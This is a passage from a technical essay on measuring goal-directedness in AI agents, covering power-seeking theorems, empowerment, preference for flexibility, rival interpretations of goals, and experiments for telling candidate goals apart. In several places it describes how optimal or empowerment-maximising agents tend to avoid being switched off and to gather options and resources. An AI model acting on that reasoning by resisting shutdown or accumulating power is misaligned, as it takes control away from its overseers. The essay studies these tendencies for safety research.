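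The five rooms lack this symmetry if the agent collects a room's utility on every step it spends there. Going Left gets the agent into room 5 two steps before it could reach any other room, so an impatient agent may prefer room 5 even if another room has higher utility. Right is then optimal only if γ² times the utility of the best open room is at least the utility of room 5, which is true for a fraction 0.8γ² of draws. That is 65% at γ = 0.9 but only 20% at γ = 0.5. Adding two steps of corridor before room 5 would restore the symmetry and bring the share back to 80% at any discount rate above zero.

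The other form does not require matched timing, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. A delay of two steps makes no difference to such an agent, because its average depends only on the states or loops in which it remains for ever. The larger set of these must contain a copy of the smaller one, and neither set may share states with the agent's other useful options. The four open rooms and room 5 satisfy these conditions.

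In many environments, someone can switch the agent off. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, while an agent that avoids it can usually end up in many others. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of final situations. Most reward functions over those situations therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. The theorem covers where an agent ends up, not the route it takes, so a robot that tends not to stay in one corner forever may still stop there for a while.

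An action can also lead to more POWER without being optimal for more reward functions, because POWER averages how much an agent could get, while the share of draws counts how often an action is best. In a small example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of draws. The same happens for the impatient agent in the five rooms at γ = 0.7. The hallway has a POWER of 0.56 and room 5 has 0.5, but Right is optimal for only 39% of draws.

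Acquiring resources usually involves some loss of utility, which also weakens the symmetry. If going Right meant losing 0.1 units of utility, it would be optimal for 70% of draws, and with a loss of 0.3 it would be optimal for only 50%.

These theorems concern optimal policies, but candidate sets allow some regret. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that a strict advantage for one action survives if the tolerance is small enough, but warns that the tolerance may have to be extremely small. In the five rooms, the advantage survives at a larger tolerance. At 0.1, some near-optimal policy starts with Right in 88% of draws, and some near-optimal policy starts with Left in 30%. These add up to more than 100% because both moves are good enough in 18% of draws. At a tolerance of 1, which is the full range of the utilities, every policy passes for every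 draw, so the difference disappears.

### Agents that don't optimise

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli ask which other decision procedures produce the same tendency. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some rearrangement of the parameter makes B more likely whenever A was more likely before. If n rearrangements do this and always give different results, then in each orbit (the set of all rearrangements of one parameter), at least n times as many members favour B as favour A.

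This covers many imperfect agents. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks better outcomes more often but sometimes picks worse ones. A third kind samples a few outcomes and takes the best. Turner and Tadepalli prove that all three favour the larger set in the same proportions, as does any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. Even an agent that tries to get the least utility favours the larger set, because the worst of the five rooms is an open one 80% of the time. Going Right is therefore weak evidence about both what an agent wants and how it chooses.

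The result doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its parameter is. It also assumes that any randomness is in the choice of outcome. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An agent that picks one of the five rooms at random ends in room 5 a fifth of the time, but one that tosses a coin at each move ends there half the time. The noisy predictions behind MEG resemble the coin-tosser when β is low, because four of the eight sequences of moves lead to room 5. For β just above zero, Left is the more likely first move in these predictions for about half of all draws, not a fifth.

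An agent is retargetable only if it is competent enough to reach the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player needs a key to leave the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, scored zero and so never got the key. Changing the rewards for items could not make it leave the room, because it never experienced those rewards. Go-Explore, a later method designed to explore thoroughly, is probably much easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because working for many tasks is part of what makes a method good.

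The same game shows how much the share of goals that fit a behaviour depends on how the goals are described. If each possible final screen has its own reward, leaving the first room is optimal for almost every rearrangement of those rewards, since far more screens lie outside the room than inside. Now suppose the player behaves the same way, but the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds. A player who stays in the first room can get only a key. The key's role in the reward can be swapped with that of any of the other three items, so leaving is optimal for at least three quarters of the rearrangements.

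Limited knowledge affects POWER as well. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent would actually come up with. In their example, one branch has two endings that are easy to find. Another has three endings, but two of them each require finding the one correct action out of an astronomical number. A perfect planner keeps more options open by taking the second branch, while an agent that hasn't found those two actions has more options it can use in the first. If that agent took the first branch, an observer who assumed perfect planning would wrongly think it was giving up options.

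### Goals that diverge late

The moves an agent makes while gathering resources aren't independent evidence of its goal, because it usually makes each move for the same reason as the last. If each move independently ruled out a fifth of the remaining goals, twenty moves would leave about 1% of the original goals.

Suppose the hallway in the five-room example were 97 steps longer, and at each extra step the agent could either walk on or leave through a side door to room 5. An agent whose goal is room 1, 2, 3 or 4 keeps walking. After 98 of the 100 moves, each of these goals has an MEG of 98 bits, the highest possible score for that many two-way choices. If the four goals were equally likely at first, the observer still has 2 bits of uncertainty about which one the agent has. Making the hallway even longer would raise the score without reducing this uncertainty.

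Turner and colleagues mention a parallel in economics, turnpike theory, which studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. The name suggests a motorway that drivers bound for different towns share until their exits.

No policy can do well on every reward function over its whole run. Turner shows this with proportional regret, which divides a policy's regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the reward function's unit or zero point. If a policy's proportional regret is 0.2 for some reward function, it is 0.8 for the same function with its sign reversed. The two values always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

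A short run can still fit every reward function. Suppose an agent spends t steps in places from which it can certainly return to its starting point within k steps, and then switches to the best policy for some reward function. Turner proves that its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the reward function is. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, the bound is 14%, so an observer who tolerates 15% regret and has seen only the first ten steps can't rule out any reward function. The first move in the five rooms is irreversible, so they don't meet the return condition, and even one move there provides some evidence.

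### Campolo's chain

In a comment on adamShimi's post, Michele Campolo describes an extreme case of late divergence. An agent in a row of states can advance or return to the start at every step. One reward function gives 1 point at state k and another gives 1 point at state k + 1, so their best policies differ only in where the agent returns to the start.

Each trip for the first policy takes k steps, so under the first reward function it earns 1/k per step. A trip for the second policy takes k + 1 steps and passes through state k on the way, so it earns 1/(k + 1) per step under either function. Under the first function that is k/(k + 1) of the best possible average. With k = 10, the figures are:

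| Policy | Reward at state 10 | Reward at state 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns back at state 10 | 0.100 per step, the best possible | 0 |
| Turns back at state 11 | 0.091 per step, 91% of the best | 0.091 per step, the best possible |

The policy that goes further is nearly optimal for both goals, while the other is useless for one of them. A longer trip also passes more states where a reward might be. A policy that turns back at state 100 has a proportional regret of 10% or less for the eleven single-state goals at states 90 to 100.

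Proportional regret is the better measure here because the rewards per step are so small. The policy that turns back at state 10 has a regret of 0.091 per step for the goal at state 11, so it would fall within an absolute tolerance of 0.1 even though it earns no reward.

### Close in actions or close in value

Regret measures how close a policy is to optimal in value, but some scores instead measure how often it does what an optimal policy would do. In the chain, two policies can have almost the same share of correct moves and very different values. The policy that turns back at state 10 makes nine of its ten moves correctly (90%) when the goal is at state 11, but it earns nothing. The policy that turns back at state 11 makes ten of its eleven moves correctly (91%) when the goal is at state 10, and it earns 91% of the maximum.

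A policy can also earn nearly as much utility as the optimal policy while taking mostly different actions. Under the graded list of utilities 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, an agent that walks to room 4 makes only its first move correctly but still gets 90% of the best possible utility.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses closeness in value. It compares the return a model achieves on a task with the return it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 0 means random performance and a score of 1 means full goal-directedness. Allowing for capabilities means that a model isn't marked down for building a poor tower of blocks if it is bad at measuring blocks. The other scores divide as follows:

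| Score or test | Kind of closeness | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set based on regret | Value | Return lost compared with the best policy |
| MEG for a known goal | Value | The policy's expected utility |
| Kosoy's score | Value | How often a random policy would do as well |
| Focus, from adamShimi | Actions | Distance to the nearest policy trained for the goal |
| Accuracy and divergence, from Arghal and colleagues | Actions | Share of optimal moves, and difference from the optimal policy's action probabilities |
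| Orseau and colleagues' test | Actions | Number of moves that are mistakes for the goal |
| Xu and Rivera's ratio | Actions | Exact match with an optimal policy |

Under Orseau and colleagues' assumptions, one trip by the agent that turns back at state 10 counts as evidence for the goal at state 11, which the agent never reaches. An agent with that goal and an unknown error rate would make these ten moves with probability 1/110, compared with 1/1,024 for random moves, though the goal at state 10 explains the trip ten times better. MEG gives the goal at state 11 at most about 1 of the 10 bits available for the trip, and only because the agent reliably avoids that state.

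Closeness in actions counts every mistake equally, whether it wastes a little time or loses the whole reward. Closeness in value weights mistakes by how much reward they lose, but it also includes goals that the agent serves only incidentally, as the longer trip serves the goal at state 10. Similarity between two networks' parameters can't replace either measure. Alex Flint, commenting on the same post, suggested that flipping the sign of one crucial parameter could turn purposeful behaviour into chaos.

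Reporting both figures for each candidate goal can prevent much of this confusion. If a policy scores 90% on moves but 0% on reward for state 11, it fails at the decisive step, which a reader could not tell from either figure alone.

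## Power wanted for its own sake, and behaviour with no settled goal

An agent might gather resources or keep its options open for several reasons. Most obviously, it may have a particular goal and need those means to reach it. The observer then only lacks information, and may learn the goal once the agent starts using what it has gathered. But the agent might also want power for its own sake, or keep its options open because it doesn't yet know what it will want. Or several goals may describe it equally well, with no further fact that makes one of them its real goal.

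### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, turn the wish for power into a quantity that an agent could maximise. They treat the agent's next n actions as a message that travels through the world and comes back through the agent's own sensors. Empowerment is the most information that the agent could send in this way:

empowerment = max over ways of choosing the next n actions of I(actions; later sensor reading)

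Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing provides about another. The formula contains no reward function. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent has zero empowerment if its actions change nothing it can perceive, and log₂ N bits if it has perfect control over N distinguishable states.

In the five-room example, an agent that looks ahead to the final room has an empowerment of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits at the start, 2 bits in the hallway, 1 bit after turning and none in any room. If its reward at each step is its current empowerment, going Right earns 2 + 1 = 3 whichever way it turns afterwards, and going Left earns 0. This reward function ranks all policies exactly as "any open room" does, so even complete knowledge of the policy can't show whether the agent wants power for its own sake or just wants to reach any open room. Ruiz-Serra,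 Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call it "goal-policy aliasing" when distinct goals lead to the same behaviour. A measurer who considered only goals about final rooms would leave out the goal of having power.

The two goals lead to different behaviour if the agent may stand still in the hallway. An agent that wants to be in an open room eventually walks into one, but an agent that wants empowerment stays where it is, because each further move would reduce its empowerment by one bit. This prediction depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it considers only its next move, the hallway and the following junction both have an empowerment of 1 bit, so it has no reason to prefer either.

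An empowerment maximiser also values control over things that are irrelevant to almost every other goal. If room 5 had a panel of ten lights that the agent could set in any pattern, that room would offer 10 bits of empowerment and the agent would go Left. POWER, averaged over goals about rooms, would not change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result about AI assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment. Such an assistant can prefer an interface that gives the person broad influence over irrelevant details to one that lets them achieve every goal they might have. In simulations of random one-step environments, they compared empowerment with a measure of how well a person could attain a range of goals and a measure of how much behaviour reveals about the goal. The three measures were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

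Klyubin and colleagues give a biological reason to expect something like this drive. An organism can try only a small fraction of possible behaviours in its lifetime, and one mistake may kill it, so it would benefit from a quick, general guide to which situations are good. More sugar around a bacterium, higher social status for a chimpanzee and more money in a person's bank account all give more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no wine to open. They regard empowerment as a stand-in for being prepared, which is in turn a stand-in for fitness. They also compare having no empowerment to being dead, so an agent that maximised empowerment would avoid being switched off even if it had no other goal.

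Salge and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment from the stronger hypothesis that organisms actually compute it, which the researchers don't propose for living things. Behaving as if maximising empowerment is poor evidence that empowerment is the final goal, because many ordinary goals would produce the same behaviour. An observer can also mistake empowerment maximisation for an ordinary goal. Klyubin and colleagues studied a standard control problem in which the goal is to keep a pole hinged to a cart upright, but they had the controller maximise only empowerment. Someone who saw such a controller balance its pole would probably conclude that its goal was to keep the pole upright.

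### Means that score as highly as ends

MEG can't be relied on to tell a wish for power from a wish for what power brings. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals, which are means that look like final goals. Let D be the agent's decisions, T the variables it cares about, and S some variables in between. If D and T are independent given S, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D),

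where each side is the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. The condition says that S screens off T: once someone knows S, the agent's decisions provide no further information about T.

Suppose a woman saves for a year to get a mortgage, and the bank decides based only on her balance on 31 December. That balance screens off the bank's decision from everything she did during the year. Her behaviour must therefore score at least as highly for wanting a certain balance as for wanting the mortgage. If she also influenced the decision by charming the bank manager during the year, the condition would fail and the theorem would not apply.

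To prove this, we can turn any utility function of T into one of S by giving each value of S the average utility that follows from it. This average doesn't depend on the policy, because S screens off T from the decisions. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, and MEG makes the same predictions from both. So every goal about T has a counterpart about S that predicts the policy equally well, and some other goal about S may predict it better.

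A means can have a much higher goal-directedness score than the end it serves. For example, an agent might be happy with any open room but always go to room 1 out of habit. The final room can score higher than the agent's satisfaction because, once the final room is known, knowing the agent's actions adds no information about whether it is satisfied.

Most means don't satisfy the condition, because an agent wants them to take different values in different circumstances. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. If the mouse always reaches the cheese, it scores 1 bit for wanting cheese and 0 bits for wanting to be on a particular side, since it ends up on each side half the time. The mouse's position doesn't screen off the cheese, because getting the cheese also depends on where the cheese was.

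Money and open hallways are more likely to look like ends than the mouse's position is, because they are useful in the same way in most circumstances. If we score only the first move in the five rooms and treat the later moves as part of the world, that move affects the final room only through the agent's position after it. "Be in the hallway" then gets the full 1 bit, and no goal about rooms can score higher. If we score all three moves of the path to room 1, "be in the hallway" still gets 1 bit but "room 1 only" gets 3, because the two further decisions the agent makes in the hallway also affect the final room and are now scored.

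MacDermott and colleagues see a practical benefit in the theorem. An agent directed at next week's outcomes must also appear directed at tomorrow's, so researchers needn't look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of goal-directedness. But for the same reason, a high score for acquiring resources is almost useless as evidence that the agent values resources for themselves.

### Not knowing what one will want

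Someone choosing a restaurant for a dinner months away may prefer a long menu because they don't know what they will feel like eating. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices of this kind, in which a person first picks a set of options and later picks one item from it. A person who knew their future taste would value a menu only for its best item, so they would value a menu of fish and steak no more than a menu with only the dish they like better. Anyone who prefers the two-dish menu to both single-dish menus must think that either dish could turn out to be the one they want.

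Kreps showed that a few mild conditions are enough to represent such preferences by a list of possible future tastes. The person must rank menus consistently and never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it. And if adding some items doesn't improve a menu, adding them to a larger menu mustn't improve that one either. The person then behaves as if they valued each menu by

V(menu) = sum over future tastes s of (utility, under s, of the best item on the menu).

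In the five-room example, going Right means choosing a menu of four rooms, and going Left means choosing a menu of one. Apart from a change of scale, the core of POWER is the same formula with reward functions in place of future tastes. Until an agent learns what it wants, it therefore behaves like one that maximises POWER. Once it knows, it should go straight to its favourite room, whereas an agent that values power for its own sake would keep putting off the choice.

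Such an agent can also seem less purposeful than it is. Suppose a card in the hallway tells the agent which of the four open rooms it will like today, with each room equally likely. An observer who can't see the card sees the agent go Right and then apparently choose at random, which scores 1 bit for the goal "any open room". If the observer sees the card and lets utility depend on both card and room, the score is 3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues similarly argue that a measurer can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of an instruction-following agent only by including the instruction among the variables.

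Kreps's formula doesn't identify the future tastes, however. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) consider someone who can choose from up to three items, say rooms 1, 2 and 3, and always prefers a longer menu. Two completely different lists of tastes can explain this preference. The first list has three possible tastes, each of which gives one room a value of 1 and the others 0. The second also has three, which rank the rooms from best to worst as 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2, with values of 2, 1 and 0 in each ranking.

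| Menu | Value with single favourites | Value with full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Any one room | 1 | 3 |
| Any two rooms | 2 | 5 |
| All three rooms | 3 | 6 |
| Room 1, or a coin toss between rooms 2 and 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| The same, plus a coin toss between rooms 1 and 3 | 2 | 5 |

Both lists of tastes put the ordinary menus in the same order, so choices among those menus can't distinguish the two lists. Dekel and colleagues solve this by adding lotteries to the menus, as in the last two rows. Someone with full rankings gains from the extra coin toss, because under the third ranking the toss between rooms 1 and 3 is better than anything else on the menu, while someone with a single favourite gains nothing.

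Suppose each of a person's possible future tastes ranks lotteries by expected utility. Dekel and colleagues prove that if a finite list of such tastes fits the person's choices among menus, no other list does. The main condition is that the person neither gains nor loses from being able to randomise over the items on a menu. A corrigendum with Todd Sarver (2007) strengthened the axioms for two of the paper's three kinds of representation, but not for the general kind used in this result. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer a shorter menu, perhaps to avoid temptation, so an agent that closes off an option may still be unsure of its future tastes.

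Even a unique list of tastes doesn't determine how probable each taste is, because a taste that is twice as likely but has utilities half as large contributes the same amount to V. Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for flexibility and random choice* shows that one can identify both the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities by also using what the person later chooses from the menus, provided they predict their own choices correctly. A single walk through the five rooms provides far too little data for this, only one comparison between two menus and one later choice.

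### When two interpretations fit equally well

So far there has been a right answer, even if the observer couldn't find it. Dennett contrasts two views on whether there always is one. On the first, whether someone has a certain belief is a fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the second, it is partly a matter of interpretation, more like whether they have talent or style.

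Dennett's own position lies between these. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but worth positing because they are useful. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost, which is well defined but useless. He argues that patterns in behaviour are real, but that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each dismissing a different part of it as noise. Even if their interpretations made different predictions, there could still be no deeper fact to show that one of them describes what the person observed really believes. Dennett took Jonathan Bennett to think that attributions of belief can always be highly determinate, but Bennett replied in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that he, too, accepted some indeterminacy.

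The five rooms can produce such a tie. Suppose an agent always goes Right and then Left, and ends in room 1 in 86% of runs and room 2 in the rest. "Room 1 only" scores 2.02 bits and "room 1 or room 2" scores 2.00. If the goal is room 1 only, the visits to room 2 are mistakes, but most mistakes should then lead to room 5. If the goal is either room, the visits to room 2 are expected, but the agent should then choose the two rooms equally often. A goal that ranks room 2 slightly below room 1, and both far above the others, can score up to 2.4 bits, but only by fitting an extra number to the data. Dennett leaves choices like this one, about whether a better score justifies a more complicated goal, to the observer.

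McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that rival interpretations are common when the observer may choose the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible input, so the ambiguity can't come from too little observation. They prove that every system has at least one interpretation under which it acts optimally. For a deterministic system, one such interpretation is always that it believes any other behaviour would remove all hope of success. That interpretation is of little use, but others are more plausible. For example, an agent that always walks to room 1 may want room 1, or it may want room 2 and believe that somebody has swapped the doors.

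Requiring an interpretation to remain consistent over time doesn't rule out rival interpretations. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a combination of goal and beliefs fits a policy now, an updated version of it will fit the policy later, at least for agents without limits such as a poor memory. They also report that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), who interpreted a system's internal states as beliefs, found that consistent interpretations, where they exist, aren't unique. These interpretations can differ greatly in character, whereas the alternatives in classical utility theory usually differ only in unit and zero point. McGregor and colleagues don't yet have a way to say which interpretation is better. An observer can rule out many of these interpretations by fixing the agent's beliefs, for example by assuming that it knows where the doors lead.

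### Does the fineness of goals rule out measurement?

Rajcic and Søgaard also hold that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid, which is one reason they deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument from fineness is that we can always add a detail to a goal, such as requiring the cheese to be mozzarella, and then we can't tell whether the system is directed at the original goal or the more detailed one.

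They doubt that looking inside the system would help. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights hold no information about the task, since running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

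We can calculate how much the argument from fineness establishes by adding a fourth move to the five-room example. In this move, the agent goes to either the window side or the door side of its final room. "Room 1" is now a coarse goal, and "room 1, by the window" is a finer one.

| Policy | "Room 1" | "Room 1, by the window" |
|---|---|---|
| Always room 1, then a coin toss | 3 bits | 1.05 bits |
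| Always room 1, then the window | 3 bits | 4 bits |

MEG separates the two goals easily. If the final room had no sides to choose between, both goals would score 3 bits. The measurer then couldn't tell which goal the agent had, but could still say how strongly it pursued either one. So fine distinctions between goals don't invalidate a score for a stated goal or class of goals.

A system has no single goal-directedness score that holds whatever goals one considers. A measurer who records only whether the agent ends in an open room gives the walk to room 1 a maximum of 1 bit, while one who records which room it enters gives it a maximum of 3 bits, and neither is mistaken. Allowing every possible goal wouldn't solve this, because every deterministic policy would then get the highest possible score.

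A goal-directedness score has a definite value only relative to a class of goals, just as speed has one only relative to a frame of reference, and this doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. However, physicists can convert speeds exactly from one frame to another, while a score for one class of goals usually gives only a bound on the score for another. For example, adding goals to a class can never lower its maximum score. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "objective".

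Their argument is stronger when the measurer is looking for a goal that nobody has thought of. If the goal depends on a variable the measurer left out, stating the class makes the omission visible but doesn't fix it.

Many ties also arise only because the observer has seen too little of the agent's behaviour, since the policy may already determine what the agent would do if someone locked room 1. An agent with no settled goal would behave differently from one whose goal is hidden. With room 1 locked, the agent with no settled goal might go to room 2 when the lights are on and room 5 when they are off. Someone could always devise a more detailed goal afterwards to fit this pattern, but none of the goals that fitted the original walk would have predicted it.

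## Changing the situation to tell the candidate goals apart

Goals that favour the same actions in one environment often favour different actions in another, so an observer who can change the environment can rule out candidate goals that no amount of watching would. For example, if an agent always walks to room 1, locking that room would show in a single run which room it chooses instead, which another hundred walks to room 1 would not reveal.

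### Choosing the next maze

Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is worth something to it. In another maze, the agent is 11 steps from x and 4 steps from y, and it heads for y. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a fifth, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of x.

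Each experiment adds inequalities on the same unknown rewards. A reward function stays in the candidate set only if it satisfies all of them, so the set can shrink but never grow. Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. Their method then has two stages:

1. Put the states in pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
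2. In each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent.

All the pairs fit into one experiment, so each experiment in the first stage halves the number of states that could be the best or the worst. In the second stage, each experiment halves the range of possible values for every remaining state at once. The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error when rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1. For an error of at most 0.01, 12 experiments are enough for five rooms and 26 for a thousand.

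The gambles also separate goals that rank the rooms in the same order. An agent might have to choose between room 2 for certain and a door that leads to room 1 nine times in ten and to room 5 otherwise. An agent with the graded list 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0 takes room 2, because room 2 is worth 0.95 and the gamble's expected value is 0.9. An agent that wants only room 1 takes the gamble.

Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed collection of environments. For each environment, their algorithm calculates how much of the candidate set the agent's least informative response would eliminate, measured by volume or by probability under a prior. It selects the environment where this amount is largest, observes the agent there, and repeats.

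This greedy choice can't be far from the best plan, because an experiment never eliminates more candidates later in a sequence than it would have earlier. If the best strategy is guaranteed to eliminate a certain share of the candidates with n environments, the greedy algorithm needs at most about 4.6n environments to come within one percentage point of that share.

Amin and Singh tested the algorithm on 10-by-10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter could only build walls. With a single maze, their best result was still off by more than 5 on at least one square's reward. After 25 mazes chosen greedily, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after only 16 mazes, and the random methods seemed to have stopped improving.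 These figures assume that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every square, which is much more than a few runs would show.

### Patience and deadlines

Agents that make mistakes in a known way require fewer experiments. If an agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, one policy determines the reward function except for one free number per state, as the formula from Cao and colleagues showed. A second policy, from an agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities, gives a second formula for the same rewards. Setting the two formulas equal produces one linear equation for each combination of state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two situations differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to an added constant.

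The equations may also have no solution. Then no single reward function explains both policies, so either the goal changed between the two situations or the agent doesn't make mistakes in the assumed way. An experimenter who picked the best-fitting reward function would miss this.

A completely impatient agent, with a discount factor of zero, maximizes only its next reward. It will pick up a key if having the key is rewarding, but not if the key is only useful for opening a chest later. A patient agent picks up the key in both cases. Comparing the two agents therefore shows whether the key is itself rewarding or only a means to a later reward.

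An experimenter can rarely adjust a trained system's patience but can often impose a deadline. Cao and colleagues show that if rewards stay the same over time, observing how choices change as a known deadline approaches can also identify the reward function up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state at a common time, and its possible paths must be varied enough. In a version of the five-room example where the agent may also wait at the start, a deadline of four moves would be enough. The intuition is that an agent that wants only the chests' contents should stop collecting keys once it has no time to use them.

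Two situations that are nearly the same may satisfy these conditions but still be useless in practice, because the equations then turn small errors in the estimated action probabilities into large errors in the rewards.

### Making goals show early

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, study how to lay out an environment so that an agent soon reveals its goal. They rate a layout by its worst-case distinctiveness, the most steps an agent can take along an optimal route to its goal before an observer can tell which goal it has. They look for small changes, such as blocking a passage, that reduce this number.

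In the five-room example the number is 2, because the routes to rooms 1 and 2 share their first two moves. Lengthening the hallway by 97 steps raises it to 99. Moving the two turnings to the near end of the hallway would bring it back to 2 without making any room further away. The measure depends on the worst pair of goals, so a building where only two rooms share a long corridor rates as badly as one where all of them do.

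Gathering resources creates this kind of shared route. A designer can shorten it by handing out the resources at the start. An agent that wanted a key to open a door can then go straight to the door. An agent that looks for more keys wants something else, or at least has a habit its task doesn't explain. Langosco and colleagues' mazes with more keys than chests worked similarly.

### Would the policy change if its actions had other effects?

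Changing the environment can also test whether a system has any goal at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If the five-room building were changed so that Left led to the hallway and Right led to room 5, an agent that wants an open room would switch to Left once it knew about the change, while a clockwork toy that always turns right would keep turning right.

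MEG can't make this distinction from the original building alone. A toy built to go Right, Left, Left gets the full 3 bits for "room 1 only", the same as an agent that goes there on purpose.

The result depends on what counts as the system. A trained network with fixed weights may keep turning right after the experimenter rewires the building, even though training in the rewired building would have produced a different policy. Rewiring the building after training tests only the policy, while rewiring it and then training again tests the policy and its training together, and the two tests can give different answers. Someone could even say that the toy's maker would have built it differently, in which case the goal belongs to the maker.

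The test doesn't identify the goal either, because agents that want room 1, room 3 or any open room would all switch to Left. To tell these goals apart, the experimenter has to rearrange what lies behind the doors.

### Rearranging the five rooms

Suppose the agent goes Right in the original layout, and the remaining candidates are the four goals of reaching room 1, 2, 3 or 4. For the first test, the experimenter closes off room 5 and puts rooms 1 and 2 behind Left and rooms 3 and 4 behind Right. Either choice eliminates half the candidates. For the second test, the experimenter puts rooms 1 and 3 behind Left and rooms 2 and 4 behind Right. An agent that wants room 1 goes Left both times, and each of the other three goals produces a different pair of choices.

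If the candidates are equally likely, each test that splits them in half provides 1 bit, so two tests are enough to identify one goal out of four, and ten are enough for one out of 1,024. If some candidates are more likely than others, the experimenter should choose tests that split the total probability, rather than the number of candidates, as nearly in half as possible.

The same two tests narrow down the goal much less if the agent may be satisfied with several rooms. There are 15 non-empty sets of the four rooms. Going Left in the first test eliminates only the three sets that contain neither room 1 nor room 2, since an agent with a satisfactory room on each side could go either way. If the agent also goes Left in the second test, ten sets remain. A better approach is to run four tests, one for each room. Each test offers the room against an alternative the agent is known not to want,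 and makes the door to the offered room slightly harder to open. The agent will choose the harder door if the room satisfies it and otherwise has no reason to, so the four results identify the set.

In the original building, an agent that wants options goes Right, just as an agent that wants room 1 does. It might even settle in room 1 every time, if it has no preference among the rooms once it is in the hallway. The experimenter can tell these two agents apart with a different arrangement, which puts room 1 alone behind one door and the other four rooms behind the other.

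| Agent | Original layout | Rooms 1 and 2 Left, 3 and 4 Right | Room 1 Left, the rest Right | Room 1 Right, the rest Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants room 1 | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Wants room 3 | Right | Right | Right | Left |
| Wants options | Right | Either | Right | Left |
| Always turns right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The last column is needed because, in the column before it, an agent that turns right out of habit behaves like one that wants options. Even with both columns, the agent that wants options behaves like the one that wants room 3. To tell them apart, the experimenter would also have to put room 3 alone behind a door, and do the same for each other room that is still a candidate goal.

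Testing an agent that sometimes makes mistakes requires repeated runs. If either kind of agent turns the wrong way one time in ten, a single run changes the odds between "wants room 1" and "wants options" by a factor of 9, and two runs with the same result change them by a factor of 81.

### Where tests fail

No experiment can distinguish reward functions that differ only in unit and zero point, or rule out that the agent has no preferences and happens to pass every test. When rewards can depend on transitions, changing the layout also can't distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping if the discount factor stays the same.

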